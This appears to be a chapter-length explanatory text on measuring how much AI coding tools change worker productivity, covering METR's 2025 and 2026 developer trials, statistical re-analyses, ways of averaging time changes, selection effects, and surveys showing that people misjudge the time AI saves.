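Developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and an *agent*, which can search a project, edit files and run commands by itself. METR paid for subscriptions and gave everyone a half-hour introductory call with basic training. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, and the developers mostly chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available.

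The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had actively worked on each issue, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 136 issues with AI and 110 without it, and the average issue took two hours. The researchers excluded three other developers, two because their projects had paused and one for cheating widely.

While the trial was still running, the researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. The experts received a description of the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and could earn at least $50 for an accurate forecast.

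### What people expected, remembered and did

| | Time change with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before each issue | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% longer. At these averages, a developer with an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI would expect to finish it in 76 minutes with AI, take 119, and afterwards believe it had taken 80.

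The developers had a reasonable idea of which issues would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. They could also tell to some extent where AI would help more. AI did not slow them down on the third of issues where they expected the largest savings, and the smaller the saving they expected, the larger the slowdown. But they were wrong about the overall effect, and several weeks of using the tool barely changed their minds.

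To judge AI's effect across all their issues after the trial, the developers again had to estimate how long the work would have taken otherwise, because nobody had done the same issue both with and without AI. They could have compared the issues they did with AI to those they did without it, but a 19% difference is very hard to notice when the average developer completed only about 15 issues, which ranged from minutes to hours of work.

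To see how developers spent their time, the researchers paid people to watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. They discarded recordings that were broken, showed cheating or did not match the reported times, which left 74 recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for the AI, and some more writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often.

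### The explanations that the researchers tested

Becker and colleagues listed 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and looked for evidence on each in the recordings, interviews, surveys and subsets of the data. They found support for five, evidence against six, and mixed or insufficient evidence on the other ten. With only 246 issues, they could not test so many explanations reliably, so they call this analysis speculative.

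One of the five supported explanations for the slowdown is the developers' optimism about AI. They were free to stop using it whenever it slowed them down, so if they had judged it correctly, they should have taken no longer with it than without it. But they believed it was helping and kept using it, so their misjudgment probably helped make them slower.

Another explanation is that the developers already knew their projects very well. Before the coin toss, they had rated how familiar they were with each type of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks and on those that needed little documentation. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said that an agent could never beat the dedicated maintainer of a specialized part of the code.

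The remaining three concern what AI could do in these projects:

- The projects were large and complex. Some developers described tools that changed unrelated parts of a file and introduced as many errors as they fixed.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's proposals, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to the code they kept.
- Much of what the developers knew about their projects was not written down. A model could not know, for example, that one odd line had to stay because older data depended on it.

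Developers who reject the AI's code have still spent time writing the prompt, then reading and testing the code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before undoing everything and starting again by hand.

The six explanations with evidence against them are mostly possible flaws in the experiment. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it, so the switch to Cursor doesn't explain the result. Developers who completed every issue they were given took 21% longer with AI. On issues with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by reported times. The recordings also showed AI use in 3 of 54 issues that should have been done without it. If anything, such cheating should make the two conditions more alike and the measured difference smaller.

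The most important of the unclear explanations is that AI may have led developers to do more than the issue required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and longer code doesn't necessarily do more. Developers who said AI had expanded their work were also slowed down less than the others. Another unclear explanation is that some developers used AI more than they normally would because they were in an experiment, but their slowdown was not clearly different from the others'.

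Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. As with the AI scribes, the tool may have been worth using for some of them even if it saved no time, but that doesn't make their time estimates correct.

### One participant's account

Ruben Bloom, who worked on the code for the discussion forum LessWrong in the study, described his experience in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. Outside the trial, he had often lost time by opening social media while a prompt was running and staying there long after the answer was ready, though he tried harder to avoid this during the trial. He also lost time repeatedly correcting the same small violations of the project's conventions, which he could have prevented by writing standing instructions for the tool.

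Bloom's choice of tasks created a selection effect that the coin toss could not remove. He did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe as neat issues, although he thought AI might have helped more with those. The researchers had noted a similar problem. They asked for issues of two hours or less, and several developers said these were smaller than their usual work. The researchers could not tell whether this made the slowdown look larger or smaller. Small, well-defined issues suit AI, but experts can also finish them quickly without it.

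METR gave Bloom the confidence interval for his own issues, which ran from 200% longer with AI to 40% shorter, so even detailed measurement did not show whether AI had helped him. He found it plausible that AI had slowed him down in early 2025, but much harder to believe that the models released in the following months would have done so.

### Objections

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI in software development, considers the trial the closest approximation to realistic conditions, though limited by its sample of 16 developers. Becker and colleagues randomized issues, not developers, so differences in skill between developers don't distort the comparison. Their interval mainly reflects how precisely they measured the effect for these 16 people. It is a weaker guide to how 16 others would have fared, particularly because the researchers did not choose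 the developers at random.

Lijo re-analyzed the trial's public data with a method that treats the developers as a sample from a larger group. It recalculates the result 16 times, leaving out a different developer each time, to see how much depends on any one person. The resulting interval for AI's effect on task time runs from 0.2% shorter to 42% longer, so it barely includes no effect. In Lijo's simulations of a trial with 16 workers, this method's intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, as intended, compared with 88% for a method that ignored which worker did each task. Lijo also calculates that reliably detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 issues and proportionally more developers.

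More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before the trial. The programmer Willison (2025) suspected that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be faster with AI.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier studies had found time savings among people with no more practice than these developers, so inexperience doesn't explain why this trial had a different result. Over 90% of the developers had already used chatbots, and most knew the editor Cursor is based on. Rush also pointed out that years of relying on AI might make people slower without it, which would make the tool look better even if it hadn't improved. He agreed that some skills may take hundreds of hours to develop, a possibility the trial could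 not test.

The data don't settle the question either. Leaving out each developer's first eight issues with AI barely changed the result, so a lack of basic skills probably didn't hold the developers back. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Adding this developer's issues to those of the other experienced developer changes the estimated effect of AI for people with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience from about 25% less time per issue to roughly no effect.

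Large, old projects are a hard setting for AI. Becker and colleagues agree, and say their results are compatible with large time savings in small new projects or in code that a developer doesn't know. They also had early evidence that agents working alone could often write the core of a solution for some of the same projects, but left out tests or documentation, or broke the style rules. Such a solution might do for a private program, but the reviewers of these projects would send it back.

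A reader of Bloom's post objected that hourly pay rewards slow work. Another replied that this would affect the comparison only if it slowed developers down more when they used AI. According to the researchers, paying for each completed issue instead might have led developers to split issues up or lower their standards.

### Three ways to average a time change

"AI made developers 19% slower" sounds like a single fact, but the same data also support other percentages, because there are several ways to average the effect over tasks of different lengths. Suppose we could time a developer on the same two issues with and without AI:

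| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short issue | 20 min | 40 min | 2.0 |
| Long issue | 200 min | 120 min | 0.6 |

The simplest summary is the average of the two ratios, 1.3, which means issues took 30% longer with AI. A manager who cares about total hours would instead divide 160 minutes by 220 and find that the work took 27% less time with AI. As in the Figma trial, adding up the minutes gives more weight to the long task, where AI helped.

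A regression on the logarithm of time gives a third answer because it estimates the *geometric mean* of the ratios. Here that is the square root of 2.0 × 0.6, about 1.1, or 10% longer. In this average, a task that takes twice as long and one that takes half as long cancel out. It describes a typical task well, but not the total hours.

In a real trial, each issue is timed only once, either with AI or without, because a developer would solve it much faster the second time. Researchers can still estimate the ratio of total hours, because it depends only on the average time in each group, and the coin toss makes the groups comparable. They can also estimate the geometric mean, which depends only on the average logarithm of the times in each group.

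Unlike the other two summaries, the average of the ratios depends on which time with AI is paired with which time without it. If the short issue had gone from 20 minutes to 120 and the long one from 200 to 40, the four times would be the same, but the ratios would be 6 and 0.2. Their average is 3.1, or 210% longer instead of 30%. A trial that times each issue once, either with AI or without it, can therefore give only a range for the average ratio.

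### 19%, 24% or 34% longer

Becker and colleagues used the regression on logarithms for their main result:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast) + e

Here AI is 1 if the coin allowed it and 0 if not, the forecast is the time the developer expected to need without AI, and e is the remaining variation. Including the forecast adjusts for the difficulty of the issue. This is safe because developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the toss could not have influenced them. The estimate of b is about 0.172. The exponential of 0.172 is 1.19, so an issue took 19% longer with AI than one with the same forecast took without it.

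Lijo reproduced this figure and then calculated the others:

| | Adjusted for forecasts | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical issue (geometric mean) | 19% longer | 23% longer |
| Total hours | 24% longer | 34% longer |

The two columns differ because the coin happened to assign slightly harder issues to AI. The developers expected that, without AI, those issues would take 116 minutes on average and the other issues 106. Becker and colleagues also reported the 34% and explained that it isn't adjusted for this difference. The adjusted figures are more trustworthy.

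The 19% and 24% estimates differ because they measure different things. Times varied more with AI than without it, even after adjusting for the forecast, and a few very long issues raise the total much more than the geometric mean. Becker and colleagues set out to measure the ratio of average times, but their regression estimates this correctly only if the unexplained variation is about the same with and without AI. Lijo found that it was somewhat larger with AI, which would by itself raise the estimate from 19% to about 23%. Lijo prefers the ratio of total hours because it is what managers usually mean by time saved.

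None of these averages shows how often AI helped. Suppose three issues took 60, 90 and 120 minutes without AI, and three comparable ones took 70, 100 and 130 minutes with it. AI may have added ten minutes to every issue, or it may have shortened a 90-minute issue to 70 and a 120-minute issue to 100 while lengthening a 60-minute issue to 130. The average increase is ten minutes in both cases, but AI helped on none of the issues in the first and two of the three in the second.

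Lijo applied this reasoning to the trial and found the data compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. Developers may have correctly remembered many issues on which AI saved them time and still been wrong about its overall effect on their time.

The trial also measured little about quality. Its closest substitute for a count of escaped defects was the time developers spent on changes after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues judged the submitted code to be of similar quality in both conditions, but no independent auditor checked the finished work for errors.

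### The firmer finding

METR considered focusing its announcement on the developers' mistaken estimates instead of the slowdown, because the evidence for the mistake is stronger. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but is far from the 20% saving that the developers remembered. Lijo's wider interval extends only to a 0.2% time saving. The researchers kept the slowdown in the headline because they trusted their measurement and did not want to play down a result that conflicted with some of their earlier work on what AI could do.

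The trial is good evidence that experienced people can use a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it saves them time. But people don't always overestimate AI. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), participants in the Copilot web server experiment estimated a gain of about 35%, which was an underestimate.

The 19% slowdown applies much less widely. Becker and colleagues stress that they did not show that AI slows down most software developers, people in other professions, or even all 16 participants, about a quarter of whom seemed to be faster with it. They also expected that better models might soon speed up the same people on the same projects. The models in the trial are now far behind the best available, so the 19% is a poor guide to current tools. METR (2026) has since repeated the experiment with newer tools, but selection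 effects made the true time change hard to determine.

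## The repeat of the developer trial: participants who would not work without AI

In August 2025, a month after publishing the first trial, METR began a second one with newer AI tools and more developers. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) and explained why they did not trust them.

Ten of the 57 developers were from the original 16, and the other 47 were new. They worked on over 800 tasks in 143 repositories, each holding the code of one project. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The method was the same as before, but METR paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

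| | Developers | Time change with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with no effect. The returning developers' interval also overlaps slightly with the first trial's, and six of the original 16 did not return, so the change from 19% longer to 18% shorter may partly reflect chance or a different mix of people. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, some writers presented the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only ten people, and the 47 new developers had a 4% time saving.

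METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. This view draws on conversations with participants, although the first trial showed how wrong participants can be about the time they save. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method "now unreliable".

### Missing developers and missing tasks

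During 2025, more open-source developers began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial required participants to give these up for about half of their tasks, and more developers than before were unwilling to do so. One participant in the first trial was invited back and wanted to help, but liked using AI too much to work without it. The trial therefore lost some of the people who expected the most from AI.

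Among the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

To see how this affects the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI shortens six of them by 10% and the other four by 60%.

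| Tasks submitted | By hand | With AI | Time change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,000 min | 700 min | 30% shorter |
| Eight, withholding two of the four | 800 min | 620 min | 22.5% shorter |
| Six, withholding all four | 600 min | 540 min | 10% shorter |

In all three cases, randomization makes a fair comparison among the tasks the developer submitted, but it gives no information about those not submitted. A larger trial wouldn't fix this, since it would only narrow the interval around 10%.

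Withholding long tasks distorts the measured saving in total time even more. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI makes 10% shorter, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Together, the tasks take 40 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 50%. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving drops to 10%.

These examples assume that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. In the first trial they were partly right, though they overestimated the savings overall. The missing tasks would therefore probably have shown larger savings than the submitted ones, though perhaps not as large as the developers expected. For this reason, METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the savings. It also thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the distortion, but that the missing developers include the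 most active AI users.

The lower pay probably kept some people away too. Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI. But expectations rose and pay fell between the same two trials, so the results alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Problems after the coin toss

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can distort the comparison even among submitted tasks. Suppose three tasks take one, two and six hours by hand, and three similar tasks take half as long with AI, an average of 1.5 hours. If the developer gives up on the six-hour task, the other two done by hand also average 1.5 hours, and AI seems to save no time. Adjusting for the developer's forecast corrects this if they expected the abandoned task to take six hours, but not if it turned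 out to be unexpectedly long.

Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The recorded time understates the benefit of AI if a developer uses it to add tests they would otherwise have skipped, and overstates the benefit if they accept worse code from it. Others said that agents had changed which kinds of tasks they took on (*task substitution*), so even an accurate measure of time saved might not match the value gained.

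The clock itself became harder to read, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Suppose an issue takes an hour by hand. With an agent, it takes ten minutes to write the instructions, 40 minutes for the agent to do the work and ten minutes to review the result. A developer who handles two such issues can instruct the second agent while the first is running, and finish both in 70 minutes. There are three ways to record this:

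- From start to finish, each issue took 60 minutes, the same as by hand.
- Counting only the developer's attention, each took 20 minutes, or 67% less.
- Both together took 70 minutes instead of 120, or 42% less.

The last figure is the most useful for a developer who does nothing else while the agents run. Even that figure is too low if the developer spends the 30 idle minutes on a third task. A trial that randomizes single tasks needs a separate time for each task, but there is no clearly correct way to divide the time when tasks overlap. METR judged this and the other problems that arose after randomization less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

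### What a re-analysis can recover

METR published the data from the second trial, so outsiders could check whether AI helped more on the kinds of tasks that developers tended to withhold. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found that tasks took 6% less time with AI across all 57 developers. The time saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast, before the coin toss, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on all other tasks.

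The difference fits METR's explanation, but it is weak evidence. TFD reported no confidence intervals. To explore how large the selection effect could be, TFD experimented with the cutoff and chose one hour because it gave larger differences, so the 12% and 5% probably exaggerate the contrast between the two kinds of task.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the one who gained most took 25% less time with AI. To get a rough idea of what the trial had missed, TFD assumed that half of the sample was missing and that the missing half resembled the tasks and developers with the largest gains, which gave a time saving of about 20%. TFD says this cannot truly correct for the selection effect, because nobody has data on the missing observations.

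In the ten-task example, if the developer withholds two of the four tasks on which AI helps most, a researcher who knows this can count each of the other two twice and recover the true saving of 30%. If the developer withholds all four, reweighting can't recover it, because the data contain no task on which AI saved 60%. TFD's 12% comes from tasks that developers were willing to risk doing by hand, so the tasks they withheld may have been quite different.

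### Other ways to run the comparison

METR's first proposal is to run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for months might do so for a few days, and researchers could more easily make sure participants finish every task. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested keeping AI out of the comparison group by, for example, lending people restricted laptops or blocking websites. They also suggested letting participants admit to cheating afterwards without a penalty, so that researchers can exclude their data.

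However, a short trial can't include the 20-hour task that one developer withheld. Higher pay would also be expensive. At the first trial's average of two hours per issue and $150 an hour, the 1,350 issues that Lijo considers necessary to detect a 10% effect would cost about $400,000 in pay alone. A short trial also doesn't solve Rush's concern that people who rely on AI may become slower without it.

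Another option is to randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for all of their tasks or none. Nobody would then have a reason to withhold particular tasks after learning which group they are in, but METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since half of them would have to give up AI completely. The estimates would also be less precise, because developers differ in speed.

Large companies can make up for some of this by studying more people. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that AI assistance increased completed tasks by 26%. An employer can randomize access to a tool that its staff do not have yet, but it would be much harder to take away one that they already use every day.

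Researchers can also use observational data, which don't require anyone to stop using AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using the same kind of staggered comparison as the study of customer support agents. The tools made coding more productive, but only part of that gain showed up in finished software. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that timed only the person writing the code could miss some of this extra work.

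Selection effects can skew observational data because firms and developers choose when to adopt AI. In many studies, researchers also have to guess who uses AI from traces such as configuration files. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, lists results from observational studies that range from no effect to 40% more merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project accepted), with some early gains fading after a few months. METR has also used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain, according to METR's *Notes*.

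### Giving everyone the same task

The remaining design is to assign tasks, as in the early Copilot experiment with the web server. Developers cannot withhold a task that the researchers chose, and everyone's results are directly comparable. But assigned tasks are less realistic and, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes, don't show whether developers get more of their actual work done. They also leave out the familiarity with a project that seemed to matter so much in the first trial. The selection effect may also remain, because the researchers now decide which tasks count, as they did in the consulting trial.

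*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a design in which no participant has to work without AI. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes by hand, then time people doing it with the latest AI. With 50 tasks that take an average of an hour with AI, testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000. However, any error in the estimates would distort the measured speedup. For example, the post estimates that a simple interpreter for the programming language JavaScript would take 80 hours to write by hand. If someone builds it in eight hours with an agent, AI seems to have made the work ten times faster, but if the job would really have taken 40 hours by hand, the true figure is five times.

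According to *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a re-analysis of the first trial, researchers are unlikely ever to repeat that trial's measurements because AI tools are now so widely used. METR has since tried a design that doesn't need a group working without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published in November 2026, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing AI model. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, about 45% less time.

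Everyone in the pilot had an AI model and the same single task, so nobody had a reason to refuse the comparison group, and nobody had other assigned tasks to divide their time between. The pilot measures how much a newer model helps compared with an older one, but not how much either helps compared with working by hand. Researchers could chain such comparisons across generations of models, but they would still need to compare the first model with people working without AI. Progress on the pilot's one task was also easy to measure, because a faster script is better. The gain could be much smaller on work that takes judgment to assess.

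## Surveys that ask workers how much AI helps

Surveys that ask workers to estimate how much AI helps them need no comparison group, so nobody has to work without the tools. METR surveyed 349 technical workers this way between February and April 2026, while it was rethinking its trials. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years and using AI to program for 19 months, and half regularly used Claude Code.

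### One question about speed and three about value

METR suspected that people who are asked about productivity usually think of speed, even when the researcher cares about value. It therefore asked about the two separately. The speed question was, in METR's summary, "how long would it have taken you to do these tasks without AI". For the other three questions, METR defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable":

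- How many months would you have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month"?
- If your team had to replace you with people who had your skills and knowledge but no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire"?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

A programmer who thinks that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should answer "two" to the first question and "half" to the third. The answer to the second could be slightly above two because several people would have to divide up the work and keep one another informed.

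The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. The median answer to the speed question was 3 times as fast, or 67% less time per task. METR had expected task substitution to make the speed figure higher than the value figures, and was surprised that the gap was not larger.

For one of the value questions, METR also asked about the year before and the year ahead. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

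The figure for March 2025 covers the period of METR's first trial, in which developers believed AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast, although it had slowed them down. The survey respondents' recalled estimate is close to what those developers believed and far from what METR measured. The respondents could still be right, because they were different people doing different work, and they were estimating value instead of time.

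### How far the answers can be trusted

METR asked about value in three ways, so it could check the answers against one another. The answers were moderately correlated, but those about months and the fraction of value differed noticeably when they should have mirrored each other. METR gave each person points for suspicious answers, such as contradictory estimates, and removed the 10 of 359 people with more than five points. Most of the main results did not depend on the exact cutoff, though the median for speed could change with it.

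Only about a third of respondents gave no suspicious answers. By far the most common problem was in how people divided their working time among activities, with some giving shares that added up to 150% or more. Many complained that the survey was long, so fatigue may explain part of this. Still, people who cannot account for the hours they worked are unlikely to be precise about how many they would have worked without AI.

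Even perfectly consistent answers would not have shown that workers' estimates were accurate, because someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles the value of their work would answer "two months", "two copies" and "half" to the differently worded questions.

Another problem is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Suppose METR had emailed 5,000 people, of whom 500 thought AI made their work 3 times as valuable and 4,500 thought it made their work 1.2 times as valuable. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second had replied, METR would have received 50 answers of 3 and 45 answers of 1.2. The median would have been 3, although 90% of the people invited would have said 1.2. Nobody knows whether the real selection effect was this strong, but METR thinks that people who finish such a survey may have unusual views on AI.

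METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew that the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed, and METR weakly favours the explanation that this knowledge made their estimates more realistic. But they may also have overcorrected, had work that AI helps with less, or had less freedom to switch to tasks on which it helps more. METR's employees were also far more likely to answer than strangers were, so their answers may be closer to those of ordinary users, while the strangers who replied may have been unusually keen on AI.

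METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work that two of them had made with AI, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because what they said their AI agents could do did not match its own sense of the tools. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

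METR therefore confirmed none of the seven claims. This is weak evidence about the typical respondent, because the people with the most extreme answers are the most likely to be wrong, and the medians would hardly change without them. METR considers the averages plausible, but suspects that people might have given lower figures if they had thought longer about the questions.

### Why people misjudge the time AI saves

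People who answer METR's questions can only guess where they would have got stuck without AI, or when they would have settled for something simpler. They may also misjudge the month they actually had, because people can mistake work that felt easy for work that went fast. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some people did short tasks with a chatbot and others did them without one. Overall, the two groups took about equally long, but those with AI rated the work 0.61 points less demanding on a 7-point scale. The researchers suggest that the lower effort may be one reason people overestimate the time saved.

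People also tend to leave out the added work of writing the prompt, waiting, and reading and checking the answer. On one task, a logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but people with AI took almost two minutes longer than those without it. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, tended to give long answers that were hard to follow.

A larger set of experiments by the same group measured the size of the error. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 American adults in total. The 24 tasks each took less than five minutes and included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake, summarizing an article in one sentence, and writing a thank-you message. Each kind of task had an easier and a harder version.

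In the second study, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take, and another 1,001 people were randomly assigned to do them alone or with GPT-4o. A hidden timer recorded how long each person took, and the researchers excluded wrong or careless answers.

| | Average prediction | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
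| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People expected tasks to take 56% less time with AI, but the tasks took only 8% less, a reduction too small to distinguish from no effect. On the easier versions, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it. Predictions for working alone were accurate, so nearly all of the error came from underestimating the time needed with AI. Just writing the prompt took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than people had expected the whole task to take. Reading and using the answer took another 37.6 seconds.

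The researchers also asked some people to predict how long the tasks would take with help from another, highly intelligent participant. These people expected to save only about 11 seconds. People therefore seem to expect AI in particular to be almost effortless to work with, beyond any general tendency to overlook the time and effort that delegating takes.

The experiment does not show that professionals overestimate their savings by the same amount. A prompt that takes 49 seconds to write is a large part of a 90-second task and a negligible part of a six-hour memo. On long tasks, the time people underestimate is more likely to be spent checking the output than writing the prompt. The participants were also paid online volunteers with little at stake, and they predicted their savings, while METR's respondents mostly estimated theirs afterward. But the developers in METR's first trial overestimated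 their savings both before and after the work.

Some surveys try to correct for the work that AI adds. In a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, 85% said that AI saved them one to seven hours a week, according to Quartz. Workday estimated that employees lost about 37% of that time to correcting, clarifying or rewriting what the AI had produced. A worker who reported saving five hours would keep a little over three. Both the original and the reduced figures rely on workers' own reports, so the reduced one may also be wrong, but a survey that leaves out this correction time will overstate the benefit.

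### How using AI changes later choices

Experience with AI might correct these errors, since people who use it can see how long it takes. In their third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 592 people to start with two tasks using AI, two tasks on their own, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

People who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started by working alone. They were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, although people who chose AI for those tasks took about seven seconds longer than people who did not. People who had started by working alone used AI about as often as those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the difference came from having used AI, not from gaining confidence in working without it.

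The effect may be simple habit. The researchers measured it only minutes after the first tasks, so it could fade or turn into better judgment over months of use. The earlier study gives some reason to doubt that judgment improves, because more frequent AI users made errors about as large as everyone else's. In METR's survey, people who use AI more and have used it for longer reported larger gains. They may benefit more, but using AI may also have raised their opinion of it.

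People may also misreport how often they use AI. In the first of the three studies, one group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, while another group, who could choose as they worked, used it for 47%. Surveys like the Danish one, which multiply how often people use a chatbot by the minutes they save each time, could therefore undercount uses and overstate the time saved per use, and these errors would partly cancel out.

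### What workers tell their managers

The errors described so far are honest ones, but *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are also lying about how much AI has helped them. The clearest figures are for a related kind of exaggeration. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 American workers by Visier, a company that sells workforce analytics, in which 48% admitted to exaggerating their use of AI or their skill with it to colleagues or leaders, and 45% felt under pressure to use AI. Visier's head of research thinks workers exaggerate more where employers require them to use AI or seem to judge them by how much they use it.

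Visier asked about AI use and skill, so the 48% is not the share of workers who overstate how much time they save. But an employee who pretends to use AI all the time would find it hard to tell the same manager that it saves no time.

Workers also face pressure to understate how much AI helps them. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted it 68% of the time if the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time if the employee had. A worker may therefore boast about AI in a meeting but not mention it when handing in a report. Whether workers overstate or understate AI's help probably depends on who is asking and why, and both pressures are likely to be stronger when the employer runs the survey than when an outside group like METR does.

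The wording of the question also matters. In a survey of 2,037 working Americans by the software company WalkMe, half said they had spent more time getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand, according to Fortune (2026). A survey that asked only how much time AI saves would have given them no obvious place to report this.

### What surveys are good for

METR still considers surveys useful because every other method also has gaps. Surveys are also cheaper than trials. METR paid about 70% of its respondents an average of $200, or roughly $50,000 in total, while pay alone for a trial large enough to detect a 10% effect would come to about $400,000. Trials are also becoming more expensive because the time tasks take without AI keeps growing relative to the time they take with it.

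Surveys can also cover work that no trial could. Gallup questioned 141,444 employed people for its latest workplace report, according to Cawley (2026), in *Study*. Among the American workers, 65% said AI had improved their productivity and 7% said it had harmed it. Such a poll gives no usable estimate of the size of the gain, but it shows how many workers believe there is one. METR also asked its respondents where AI had helped them most and how they review its work, which timing tasks can't reveal.

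Researchers can also ask the same people the same questions again, as METR hopes to do. For example, a programmer might always report a multiplier 1.5 times the true one. If AI multiplies the value of their work by 1.2 this year and 1.6 next year, they will report 1.8 and then 2.4. Both figures are too high, but the increase of a third between them is correct. This works only if the programmer's error stays constant, which is doubtful if using AI makes people more optimistic about it. A second survey in March 2027 would also show whether respondents report the 2.5 times they predicted.

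For AI companies that want to track how much AI speeds up their own research, METR recommends defining the question carefully and asking about value instead of speed. It also recommends larger samples, because some earlier surveys inside AI companies had fewer than 20 respondents.

METR's other main recommendation is to ask managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more valuable their employees' work has become. It expects these respondents to be less biased because they are closer to the people who decide whether the tools are worth paying for. A manager can also compare several people's work, which an individual worker can't easily do.

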